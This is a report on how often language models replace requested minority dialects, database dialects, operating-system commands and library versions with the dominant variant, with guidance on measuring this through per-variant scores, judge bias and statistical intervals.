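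One common adjustment divides the log probability by the length of the text in characters or bytes, as *TokSuite* (2025) does. This makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but the result no longer gives the odds that the model will write one text rather than the other. Comparing the same two texts with and without the cue is often better, because any bias that is equal in both conditions cancels out.

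### Estimating the frequency ratio

If a model's training corpus is public, a tester can search it for each form and calculate the ratio of the counts. The raw counts need checking because a search for the Mac command also finds forum posts that quote it as a mistake. Suppose a search finds 10,000 passages with the GNU form and 400 with the Mac form, a ratio of 25:1. If a hand-checked random sample shows that 95% of the GNU passages but only half the Mac passages are genuine examples, the corrected ratio is 9,500 to 200, or 47.5:1.

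A manual page copied to 1,000 websites counts as one document or 1,000, depending on whether the developer removed duplicates before training. Some developers repeat the sources they consider best, so the tester should weight each source by how often it appeared in training. It also helps to count the forms separately in passages that mention macOS, to show how reliable that cue was during training.

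An open corpus is only a stand-in for a closed model's training data. White and Arase note a similar limitation in their word frequencies, which came from a general-purpose list that may not match the data their models were trained on. If several open corpora all favor the same form, it is reasonable to infer that the form also dominates a closed model's data, but not to infer the exact ratio. Testers should therefore report a range and be wary of fitting a precise curve to it.

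### How averages hide the problem

Suppose 95% of a service's users need the common variant and 5% need the rare one. A model that answers 97% of the common requests and 40% of the rare ones correctly has an overall accuracy of:

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94%

That model fails most of the people who need the rare variant, even though it looks good. Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging, where high overall accuracy can hide a consistent failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer.

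The average can also steer developers toward the wrong improvement:

| Model | Common variant | Rare variant | Usage-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 40% | 94.2% |
| Better on the common variant | 99.5% | 40% | 96.5% |
| Better on the rare variant | 97% | 80% | 96.2% |

The usage-weighted average is slightly higher for the model that still fails 60% of rare requests. This average is useful for estimating how often a randomly chosen request gets a correct answer, but it depends on whose requests are counted. In a company where 60% of requests concern the rare variant, the original model's average is 63%.

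Worst-variant accuracy, the score on whichever variant the model handles worst, can't hide a failure in this way. But it becomes unreliable with many variants, because the lowest of many scores from small samples is often low by chance. If a model had a true accuracy of 90% on each of 20 variants and the tester used 50 items for each, the worst score would typically be about 82%. Worst-variant accuracy also doesn't show how many variants are affected.

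Per-variant results avoid both problems and let readers apply their own weights. A report should give them first, with the number of items and an interval for each variant. A usage-weighted average is also useful if the report states the weights.

### Judges that share the bias

Testers often use another language model to grade answers, and that model may also favor the common variant. Giving it the correct answer doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade only by the reference. Models often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. With plausible replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, so stronger judges can be much better. More detailed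 instructions and worked examples didn't remove the problem. A judge with this weakness might reject a correct Mac command because it differs from the more common GNU form.

A judge from a different company may still make the same errors as the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors coincided more among more accurate models.

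A judge can agree closely with human graders and still be seriously biased. In the invented example, suppose a judge accepts 12 of the 60 GNU answers as correct Mac answers and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with an expert on 388 of the 400 items, or 97%, but lowers the measured substitution rate from 30% to 24%. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for judges whose error rates differ across parts of a test, and the natural way to divide this test is by variant.

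Running the code avoids the need for a judge. For prose, Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample and using it to correct the judge's scores, a method called *prediction-powered inference*. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

If experts find 15 substitutions in a random sample of 50 BSD items and the judge finds 12, the correction is six percentage points (3/50), which raises the estimate from 24% to 30%. The interval has to include the uncertainty of the correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-graded items. The sample must be random, because a sample of easy cases would miss the judge's mistakes.

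### Faulty items

Translated or adapted test questions can contain the wrong variant. If a tester translates an English question into Portuguese with software that favors Brazilian usage, the question itself cues a Brazilian answer. A Canadian tax question adapted from an American one may ask about a tax form that doesn't exist in Canada. People who use the rare variant should write the questions that test it, or at least check every word.

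An ambiguous prompt can make a valid answer look like a substitution. "On BSD" is ambiguous, for example, because OpenBSD accepts the GNU form of `-i`. A tester can give the prompts to several experts and drop any item where they disagree about which variant is meant or accept both answers. Calderon and colleagues similarly discarded a fact if any question about it needed clarification or had several answers, which reduced 5,000 candidates to about 2,200.

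### Small samples and many tests

Rare variants tend to have small test sets, because few people can write the items. The usual 95% interval, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, is then too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 questions this interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no substitutions on 20 items, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 16%.

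Items that test the same rule aren't independent. Suppose the 200 BSD items cover only ten rules, with 20 items each, and results within a rule correlate at 0.3. The effective number of items is then 200/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30, and the interval around the 30% substitution rate widens to roughly 17% to 48%. Asking the same question repeatedly has a similar effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples such groups whole. But Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for grouping also fail in small samples, so covering more rules is better than adding items to the same ten.

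A test set large enough to find substitution may still be too small to compare remedies. With separate sets of independent items, detecting a drop in the substitution rate from 30% to 15% in four experiments out of five takes about 120 items per condition. Detecting a drop from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250. Testing the same items before and after the remedy usually reduces these numbers, because the tester can ignore items whose result didn't change. For this paired comparison, McNemar's test checks whether significantly more items changed in one direction than in the other.

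Ten models, five pairs of variants and four levels of cue give 200 substitution rates to compare. If a remedy had no effect on any of them, about ten comparisons would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all 408 of its main comparisons together. The correction has to cover every comparison made, because correcting only for those that looked interesting would understate the risk.

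## How often do models replace minority dialects with the standard one?

When a prompt doesn't say which variety of a language to use, most models write in the one that dominates their training data. Asking for a less common variety helps. In Portuguese, the best recent models comply almost completely, but many others still use the dominant forms or mix the two varieties. No single substitution rate covers all dialects, partly because most studies measure something else, such as how typical a text is of one variety or how well a model answers questions in it.

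### American and British English

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, traced American and British English from training data to the text models generate. They collected 1,813 pairs of matching words, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". Counting both words of each pair in a corpus gives the share of uses that are American.

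Word pairs miss differences in phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". To capture these, Nayeem and Rafiei devised a score called DiAlign. It splits a text into overlapping phrases of two to five words and discards those that contain names or consist only of very common words. It then looks up how often each remaining phrase appears in American books (A) and British books (B), and counts the phrase toward the variety that uses it more:

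phrase score = |log₂(A/B)| × |A − B| / (A + B)

If the phrase contains a word from the 1,813 pairs, DiAlign multiplies its score by 1.5.

Suppose only two phrases in a text count. "At the weekend" appears eight times per million phrases in British books and once per million in American ones, so it scores 3 × 7/9 = 2.33 for British English. "Color of the" appears six times per million in American books and 1.5 times in British ones, so it scores 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8 for American English. The American share is 1.8/(1.8 + 2.33) = 44%, so DiAlign classifies the text as British. DiAlign correctly classified 93% of 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost's US coverage and half from the BBC's coverage of England.

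All six pretraining corpora in the study contained more American forms than British ones. The average American share of the spelling pairs ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels. For the vocabulary pairs, it ranged from 61% to 75%. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76.17% of the 28.9 million matching words were American. The share was 80.94% in the datasets that developers use for preference, reward and safety training. The vocabulary counts are rough, because a word such as "lift" is also an ordinary verb in both American and British English.

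These imbalances are mild. A share of 76% is a ratio of about 3.2:1, and 81% is about 4.2:1, compared with 50:1 in the earlier sed example. A cue that favored British English by 5:1 would therefore make the British form more likely, and an explicit request for British English should be a much stronger cue. Lack of knowledge is also unlikely to explain most of the American forms, since the post-training datasets alone contain nearly seven million British ones.

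### From training data to finished text

Most tokenizers also split American forms into fewer tokens. In eight of the nine that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, British spellings took about 3% to 5% more tokens than American ones, and in all nine, British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more. Even the tokenizer of StableLM-2, which comes from a British company, splits every word in the 1,813 pairs exactly as GPT-4's does.

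The researchers compared pairs of sentences such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", using only pairs with equal token counts to separate the effect of tokenization from a preference for one spelling. They tested five families of models, each before and after post-training. All ten models had a higher average loss per token on the British sentences, and the gap was larger after post-training in every family. In Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 0.189 to 0.264. For a six-token sentence, those gaps would make the American version 3.1 times as likely as the British one before post-training and 4.9 times as likely after.

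This growth is consistent with preference training sharpening the skew, but post-training includes other steps that could also explain it. The sentences contain no cue, so the result describes the model's default rather than its response to a request.

For that, Nayeem and Rafiei gave ten models 300 questions from web searches and 300 from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, none of which contained a word from the pairs. They asked for answers of 50 words, either in "English" or in "British English". DiAlign classified these percentages of the answers as American:

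| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76 | 42 | 73 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Falcon3-7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |

Asking for British English lowered the American share by 24 to 42 percentage points in the seven larger models, but by only 3 to 8 points in the three smallest.

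The remaining 30% to 51% in the larger models is not a substitution rate, because a 50-word answer may contain hardly any words that differ between the two countries, and DiAlign then classifies it by slight differences in phrase frequency. Its 93% accuracy on news may not carry over to these answers, since HuffPost and the BBC also differ in subject and house style. Scoring British people's answers to the same questions would show how much of the remainder comes from the method. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025.

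### European and Brazilian Portuguese

*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations, each with two to six user messages that don't reveal which variety of Portuguese the user speaks. In one, a user whose car is at the garage asks what transport to take instead, so the reply could use either the European *autocarro* or the Brazilian *ônibus* for "bus". The researchers ran each conversation three times, once with no variety specified, once with a request for Brazilian Portuguese, and once with a request for European Portuguese. The request appeared only in the first message. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every reply, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European).

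| Model | No variety specified | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.5 | 11.9 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Sabiá-4 (specialized in Brazilian) | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| AMALIA-9B (specialized in European) | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

The scores look reliable. On a sample of 200 replies, the judge's scores correlated more strongly with those of two human experts (0.83) than the experts' scores did with each other (0.75). The judge, Gemini, also graded its own replies, but Gemini still scored 98.7 on requests for European Portuguese when Gemma 4 31B did the grading.

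When the user didn't specify a variety, 18 of the 20 models scored below 50. But a model that defaults to Brazilian Portuguese may still know European Portuguese. Sabiá-4's score rose from 8.1 to 87.2 when the user asked for European Portuguese, so it had clearly learned a good deal of it. Qwen3-8B reached only 32.7, and we can't tell from this test whether it lacked the European forms or failed to use them.

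AMALIA-9B, which was trained specifically for European Portuguese, made the opposite error. Its replies kept many European features even when the user asked for Brazilian Portuguese. This suggests that models default to whichever variety their training favored, and that European Portuguese isn't simply harder to write.

An average score doesn't show whether a model mixes dialects within a reply. A score of 50 could mean that half the replies were European and half Brazilian, or that every reply mixed the two. When the experts read a sample of replies to requests for European Portuguese, they found that weaker models often combined Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A test that only looked for *autocarro* would count such a reply as correct.

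### Drift over a conversation

Asking for European Portuguese once, at the start of a conversation, was often not enough to keep a model writing it. Ferreira and colleagues compared the first three replies in each conversation. Models whose first replies were strongly European generally kept writing that way, though Llama was an exception. Models that began with weaker European Portuguese tended to drift toward Brazilian forms. Models did not drift this way when the user had asked for Brazilian Portuguese or had specified no variety.

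The drift could come from the growing distance between the request and the current turn, or from the model's own replies, which become part of the prompt. Once the model has written *ônibus*, for example, that word is a cue for more Brazilian Portuguese. Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the model's earlier replies with ones in correct European Portuguese. If the drift stopped, the model's own wording would be the likely cause, whereas continued drift would point to distance from the request.

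A test with one question per conversation misses drift. Suppose a model substitutes Brazilian forms in 5% of first replies, 15% of second replies and 30% of third replies. A single-turn test would report 5%, although the average over three turns is 17%. The share of conversations with at least one substitution would be between 30% and 50%, depending on how often the errors occur in the same conversations. Testers should report a rate for each turn and treat each conversation as one group when they calculate confidence intervals.

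### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Arabic is the clearest example of how a model can understand a dialect without writing it. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of formal writing and education, but people grow up speaking regional dialects. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on eight dialects and found that when a reply didn't match the dialect, it was usually in standard Arabic. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic. When models did write in dialect, they weren't noticeably less fluent.

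More recently, *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension and production of dialects from 13 countries separately. Models answered multiple-choice questions about conversations in each country's dialect, continued conversations in that dialect, and translated standard Arabic into it. Hala-9B, a model built for Arabic, answered 73% of the dialect questions correctly, but only 1.6% of its continuations matched the requested dialect. On a scale from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal, its translations averaged 0.06, compared with 0.61 for human translations. Hala-9B was therefore replacing dialects with standard Arabic even though it could often answer questions about them correctly.

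GPT-5 answered 94.8% of the dialect questions correctly, and 45.4% of its continuations matched the requested dialect. Many of the mismatches were probably neighboring dialects or classifier mistakes rather than standard Arabic, because GPT-5's translations were as dialectal as the human ones. The classifier, a program that labels the dialect of a text, counted only the exact country's dialect as a match, and it easily confuses closely related dialects. When the researchers asked for standard Arabic, it labeled only 72% of GPT-5's replies as standard.

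*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) reports that Arabic models often either default to the standard language or mix dialects indiscriminately.

*Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) found no sign that models convert dialect into standard Arabic internally and then fail to convert it back. It compared five models' internal representations of the same sentences in standard Arabic and 25 city dialects. The representations overlapped heavily, but those of the dialects were not especially skewed toward standard Arabic. The test is fairly rough because it matched tokens by their position in the sentence, and the same position in two translations may hold different words. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a preference for standard Arabic in the output must reflect its dominance inside the network.

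### Lower accuracy is a different problem

The same preference appears within Egypt. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi, the country's second most spoken dialect. They took sentences from a Sa'idi corpus and made two versions of each, one with Cairene forms and one with meaningless forms as a control. Four of the five models gave the Cairene version the highest probability about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was usually still Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so about half the time. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi one still ranked above the meaningless one in about 90% of cases, so the models generally distinguished Sa'idi from nonsense even when they gave Cairene a higher probability.

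Eida and colleagues then put the same kinds of forms into multiple-choice exam questions. In questions otherwise written in standard Arabic, Jais-2-8B scored 65.4% with one Cairene form and 64.3% with one Sa'idi form. With two or more forms, it scored 64.5% for Cairene and 61.2% for Sa'idi. NileChat-4B missed 30% of the questions it had answered correctly with a Cairene form once a Sa'idi form replaced it. It missed 28% when the change went the other way, so most of the loss reflects unstable answers rather than a particular difficulty with Sa'idi.

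A model may answer these exam questions incorrectly because it misinterpreted a word or lacked the relevant knowledge, and its choice of option doesn't show which dialect it would have written, so wrong answers can't be counted as substitutions. The same applies to *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), which found that the accuracy of 19 open models varied substantially between dialects. The sentence comparison comes closer to measuring substitution, although the researchers didn't ask any model to write in Sa'idi.

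Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. *NorEval* (2025) estimates that 10–15% of the population uses Nynorsk. *norregel* (2026) tested models on numerical facts in Norwegian law, using the same questions in both standards. Over 7,040 pairs of answers, models were right only in Bokmål 173 times and only in Nynorsk 146 times. This difference of 0.4 percentage points could easily be chance. Two models did worse in Nynorsk, however, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had 11 answers right only in Bokmål and none right only in Nynorsk. These scores don't measure whether models reply in Bokmål to questions in Nynorsk.

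For Cantonese, there is a direct count of the language of the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gave two models safety-test prompts in Cantonese:

| Language of the reply | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully Mandarin | 42% | 43% |
| Cantonese mixed with Mandarin | 7% | 42% |
| Fully English | 50% | 3% |

So at most 1% and 12% of the two models' replies, respectively, were fully in Cantonese. The models failed in different ways, which a single figure for "not Cantonese" would not show. Neither model's developer listed Cantonese as a supported language, so the result may not apply to models that do support it.

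### When the user may prefer the standard variety

Someone who writes in a dialect may still want a reply in the standard variety. Many Cantonese speakers write formal texts in standard Chinese, which is close to Mandarin, and might accept a reply in it. Some of the standard-variety replies in such tests may therefore be what the user wanted.

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, strongly defaulted to standard English. They sent it about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted the distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. For Standard American English, the replies contained 77.9% as many of these features as the messages did. The figure was 72.2% for Standard British English, 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English, 10% for Kenyan English, and between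 2% and 4% for Irish, Scottish, Jamaican, Singaporean and African American English. The British figure overstates how British the replies were, because all the British grammatical features that appeared in them are also normal in American English.

These figures aren't error rates, because the prompts asked only for a reply. A person who receives a letter in Jamaican English doesn't have to answer in it, and an imitation may be unwelcome. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the sender's style, native speakers rated its replies as more stereotyped and as showing less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations showed more understanding and sounded warmer, but they were even more stereotyped.

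Replying in the standard variety also has drawbacks. Native speakers of the eight less standardized varieties rated GPT's ordinary replies as more condescending and demeaning than speakers of the two standard varieties did. For Arabic, Robinson and colleagues point out that a formal answer to an informal message sounds unnatural, and that many people with little schooling aren't proficient in the standard language. Such a reply may be hard for them to use.

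If a user explicitly asks for a particular variety, the correct reply is in that variety, whatever other users might prefer. The Portuguese scores and GPT-5's Arabic translations suggest that newer models follow such requests better, but those tests don't cover the English varieties for which GPT-3.5 did worst. If a user writes in a dialect without requesting a variety, a tester can't assume which one the reply should use. Speakers of that dialect would have to choose between two replies with the same content, one in the dialect and one in the standard variety.

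## How often do models write for the wrong operating system, database or library version?

The large software benchmarks show that models often fail on less common systems, but few record whether the failed code would have worked on a more common one. The most direct evidence of substitution comes from library versions, where models sometimes use an old function even though the prompt describes its replacement. The evidence from databases is indirect but fairly strong. Failures on operating systems and in very new programming languages seem to have mostly other causes.

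Software is still the best place to look for substitution because a computer can check the answers. A tester can also set the same task for several systems and run failed code on all of them, as in the sed test described earlier. Most benchmarks don't run failed code on the other systems.

### Operating systems

Programs that work on both Linux and Windows often contain separate code for each. In OS-Bench, Jin and colleagues tested whether agents can write the code for one system when it is missing. They ran the tests of open-source projects on both systems to find code that only one system used, then removed that code and asked an agent to restore it. Of the 140 tasks, 91 required Linux code and 49 required Windows code. A solution counted only if the program worked on the target system and still passed its tests on the other.

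The best result was 26.4% on the Linux tasks and 20.4% on the Windows tasks. This gap can't be attributed to a preference for Linux, because the two sets contained different tasks and the agents used different tools. The three Linux tools didn't run in the Windows test environment, so agents there used a separate one called Win-agent. On the Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11.0% with one tool and 23.1% with another, a difference about twice as large as the gap between the best Linux and Windows results.

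Jin and colleagues examined 35 runs in which GPT-5.6-Sol failed to get the program working on Linux, and these failures don't look much like substitutions either. In 18 of the runs, the agent didn't write all of the missing code. In 19, it skipped some of the required tests when it checked its own work. One would expect such mistakes on large tasks, and the average task involved seven files and 271 lines of system-specific code. Linux is also the system most familiar to agents, so a bias toward the more familiar system can't explain these failures.

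Keeping the original system working was a large part of the difficulty. Without that requirement, the best results would have been 54.9% on Linux and 26.5% on Windows. Among GPT-5.6-Sol's best runs, 28 of the 50 patches that worked on Linux had no confirmed pass on Windows, while only 3 of the 13 that worked on Windows had no confirmed pass on Linux. Overwriting Windows code with Linux code, instead of adding the new code beside it, would produce this pattern, but so would accidentally breaking shared code. Jin and colleagues didn't sort these failures by cause.

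The complaints about Cursor and Antigravity don't show how often agents type Unix commands into PowerShell, but OS-Bench could help to measure this. Win-agent runs its commands in PowerShell, so a researcher could count the commands in its logs that only a Linux shell would accept. Jin and colleagues audited only Linux runs.

QuoteBench, by Li and colleagues, ran the same commands with GNU and BSD tools and found that an extra layer of quotation marks, which a remote connection can add, broke them in both environments. This comparison doesn't measure substitution, because the tasks test quoting rather than the options on which GNU and BSD differ.

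### Databases

Most databases accept queries written in SQL, but each has its own dialect. Here is how four of them get the year from a date:

| Database | Expression |
|---|---|
| SQLite | `strftime('%Y', date_col)` |
| PostgreSQL | `EXTRACT(YEAR FROM date_col)` |
| MySQL | `YEAR(date_col)` |
| ClickHouse | `toYear(date_col)` |

Researchers usually test models on SQLite, which makes it the natural baseline. But the training data may well contain more SQL written for MySQL, PostgreSQL or Oracle, so SQLite isn't necessarily the common dialect that models substitute for rarer ones.

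In *PolySQL*, Perlitz, Venezian and colleagues (2026) copied the databases behind 300 test questions from SQLite into five other systems. They asked 16 models to write queries for each system, then compared the results with those of correct queries run on SQLite. The prompt named the dialect and gave five tips on its syntax, so a model that still used SQLite's syntax made an override error.

Every model scored lower on the other databases than on SQLite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of these rather old models, scored 63.1% on SQLite and between 45.2% and 50.0% on the others. Perlitz and colleagues report an average drop of 10.1%, although the scores in their table imply a drop of about 12 percentage points, from 48.8% to 36.5%. The rankings also changed. Llama 3.1 405B tied for second place on SQLite but came ninth on Snowflake, a commercial cloud database.

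To find out why, they looked at *gap errors*, which are questions that a model got right on SQLite and wrong on another system. A language model sorted these errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of gap errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong filters, joins or other logic | 61.2% |
| Wrong grouping, totals or order | 10.9% |
| Tables or columns that don't exist | 9.0% |
| Dialect syntax | 7.7% |
| Problems with the test itself | 11.1% |

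Perlitz and colleagues conclude that a change of dialect mainly damages the model's reasoning, but their scheme counts many dialect errors under other categories. SQLite enforces data types loosely, so a query can treat a date as a number, while PostgreSQL enforces them strictly. The instructions to the sorting model label such habits "SQLite-isms" and classify them as logic errors. Violations of PostgreSQL's stricter grouping rules are classified as grouping errors. A query that works on SQLite but fails on PostgreSQL for one of these reasons is a substitution by any reasonable definition. The 7.7% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of dialect errors, and it is not a share of all errors.

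Some gap errors, on the other hand, have nothing to do with dialect. Models also got questions right on another system and wrong on SQLite. Perlitz and colleagues don't give that figure, but their averages allow a rough estimate. They report an agreement of 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With accuracies of 48.8% and 36.5%, chance alone would produce the same verdict on 50% of the questions:

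actual agreement = 0.50 + 0.39 × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.70

So the verdicts differed on about 30% of the questions. Given the 12-point drop, about 21% of the questions must have been answered correctly only on SQLite and 9% only on the other system. If answers are equally unstable in both directions, ordinary instability accounts for roughly two-fifths of the questions answered correctly only on SQLite.

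### Sixteen dialects

*UNIQL* (Gao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 16 dialects, with the same 1,534 questions in each. The best of the 13 models tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.6%. It answered 20.1% of the questions correctly in all 16 dialects, a figure that can't exceed its score on the hardest dialect, 37.7%.

The models scored highest on Oracle, averaging 48.9%, compared with 46.6% on SQLite. They scored lowest on Druid and Teradata, two systems for analyzing large amounts of data, at about 29% each. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because Oracle has more public documentation than Druid or Teradata. They didn't measure the training data, so this is a guess, but it is supported by how an automatic translator performed. The translator had more trouble turning SQLite queries into Oracle's dialect than into most others, so Oracle's high score doesn't come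 from a close resemblance to SQLite.

Their analysis of Claude's failures shows how much the kind of error varies:

| Dialect | Accuracy | Syntax and function errors, share of failures | Syntax and function errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 63.8% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| SQLite | 59.8% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| PostgreSQL | 55.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Druid | 39.9% | 56.4% | 33.9% |
| Teradata | 37.7% | 57.4% | 35.7% |

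On PostgreSQL, Claude almost always wrote a valid query. When it failed, it had usually misread the question or the data, a general difficulty that affects SQLite just as much. On Teradata, more than a third of all the queries used syntax or functions that the system rejects. The average over 16 dialects hides this difference.

A rejected query could be a substitution or could come from a knowledge gap. The error categories don't separate the two, because an invented function counts the same as one borrowed from another dialect. Gao and colleagues already have working copies of the databases in all 16 systems, so they could run every rejected Teradata query on the other 15 to find those written for the wrong database. A recognition test would help show whether Claude knew the right form.

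### The worst database for each model

Royer, Oester and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Cross-Dialect Gap*, reported worst-variant accuracy, here each model's lowest score among four systems. For every model, it was 8 to 17 points below the SQLite score on the main benchmark. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | SQLite | PostgreSQL | MySQL | ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
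| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3 | 65.8 | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 46.4 | 41.9 | 42.7 | 38.2 |
| Ministral 3-14B | 54.4 | 51.4 | 52.9 | 37.4 |

The drop didn't clearly depend on model size. Gemini lost 10.1 points on its worst system and the tiny Gemma model lost 8.2, though Gemma also started from a lower score. Larger models are better at SQL in general, but they still do worse in rarer dialects.

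These results are also evidence against the claim that a change of dialect damages reasoning. Royer and colleagues had the same models write a dialect-neutral plan, which an ordinary program then translated into each dialect, and the drop shrank to at most 2.3 points. If faulty reasoning had caused the drop, a program that only translates could not have fixed it. Part of the improvement is automatic, since one plan can't be right for SQLite and wrong for ClickHouse unless the translation fails. But random instability can't explain the original drop, because ClickHouse had the lowest score for every model. Most of the drop must come from details of the dialect, such as syntax, data types and the handling of missing values.

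Some of these errors may not be substitutions, because a model may never have learned the relevant detail of ClickHouse. But the models have learned a lot about ClickHouse. Even the weakest in the table answered more than a third of the ClickHouse questions correctly, and the models usually did better on MySQL with the same question and data. The errors seem most likely to come from a mixture of overridden cues and small knowledge gaps.

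Knowledge of one dialect helps with others too. When Royer and colleagues trained Ministral 3-8B further on SQLite queries, its score rose by 7.9 points on SQLite and by 11.9 on ClickHouse. Osgood's work on human learning would predict this, because queries are written mostly the same way in every dialect.

### Library versions

Programmers use *libraries*, collections of ready-made functions that change from one version to the next. A new version may rename a function, change what it accepts or remove it. The dominant neighbor here is usually an older version of the same library. A function that was current for ten years has ten years of examples online, while its replacement may have only a few months' worth.

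When developers plan to remove a function, they first mark it as *deprecated*. It usually keeps working for a while, so a test that only runs the code can miss the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and others that models used deprecated functions at a rate of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. A deprecated call is by definition written for the old version, so this comes close to a true substitution rate, though it doesn't show whether the models could have produced the replacement.

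Ashik and colleagues also cite GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark whose prompts ask for code that works with a particular version of a library. The best models succeeded on 48% to 51% of its tasks. A failed program may contain any kind of mistake, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models wrote for the wrong version.

For their own experiment, Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes to Python libraries from after December 2023. They tested 11 models whose training data ended earlier, and each prompt described the change. This design takes a missing rule out of the picture, because the model only has to follow what it has just read. With the full documentation, instructions to reason first and a request to check the result, the models still ignored the change in 195 of 2,970 attempts. A second model sorted these failures:

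| What the model did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out what the update required | 82 | 42.1% |
| Used only the old function | 32 | 16.4% |
| Mixed old and new | 24 | 12.3% |
| Wrote irrelevant code, or something else | 57 | 29.2% |

The 32 cases are override errors and the 24 are blends, and together they make up about 2% of all attempts. The true rate is higher, because some omissions are also substitutions. For example, NumPy, a library for numerical work, introduced the function `unique_values` in 2024. GPT-4o mini was asked to use it but used the much older `unique`, and Ashik and colleagues count this as an omission. In about 200 more attempts, the model chose the right function but gave it the wrong inputs, which may sometimes have been those of the old version. If the model was returning to the old version in every omission and every case of wrong inputs, the rate would be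 close to 12%.

So the rate is between 2% and 12%. The models were already old when the study appeared, and they had about as much help as a prompt can give. When the prompt gave only a short description of the change, the models ignored it in about a quarter of their attempts. Nearly half of the programs that used the new function and then crashed did so because of mistakes unrelated to versions, such as syntax errors.

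Adoption also depended on the kind of change. When the prompt included the documentation, models adopted 95% of the replacements for deprecated functions and 97% of the new functions, but only 87% of the changes to existing functions, where the name stays the same but the correct inputs differ. Osgood's account would predict interference in this last group, but a simpler explanation is that a change to one input is easier to overlook than a new name.

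### When nobody asks for a version

Models also choose versions themselves. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to specify a version for each library they used. All ten favored the same small set of popular releases, typically released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended.

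Ignorance of newer releases can't fully explain a lag that long, because the training data covered the months in between. Popularity is a better explanation, since a new release needs time to accumulate examples. The prompt didn't name a version, so these choices are defaults rather than override errors. An old release isn't necessarily wrong, but it is if it has a security flaw or doesn't work with the rest of the program.

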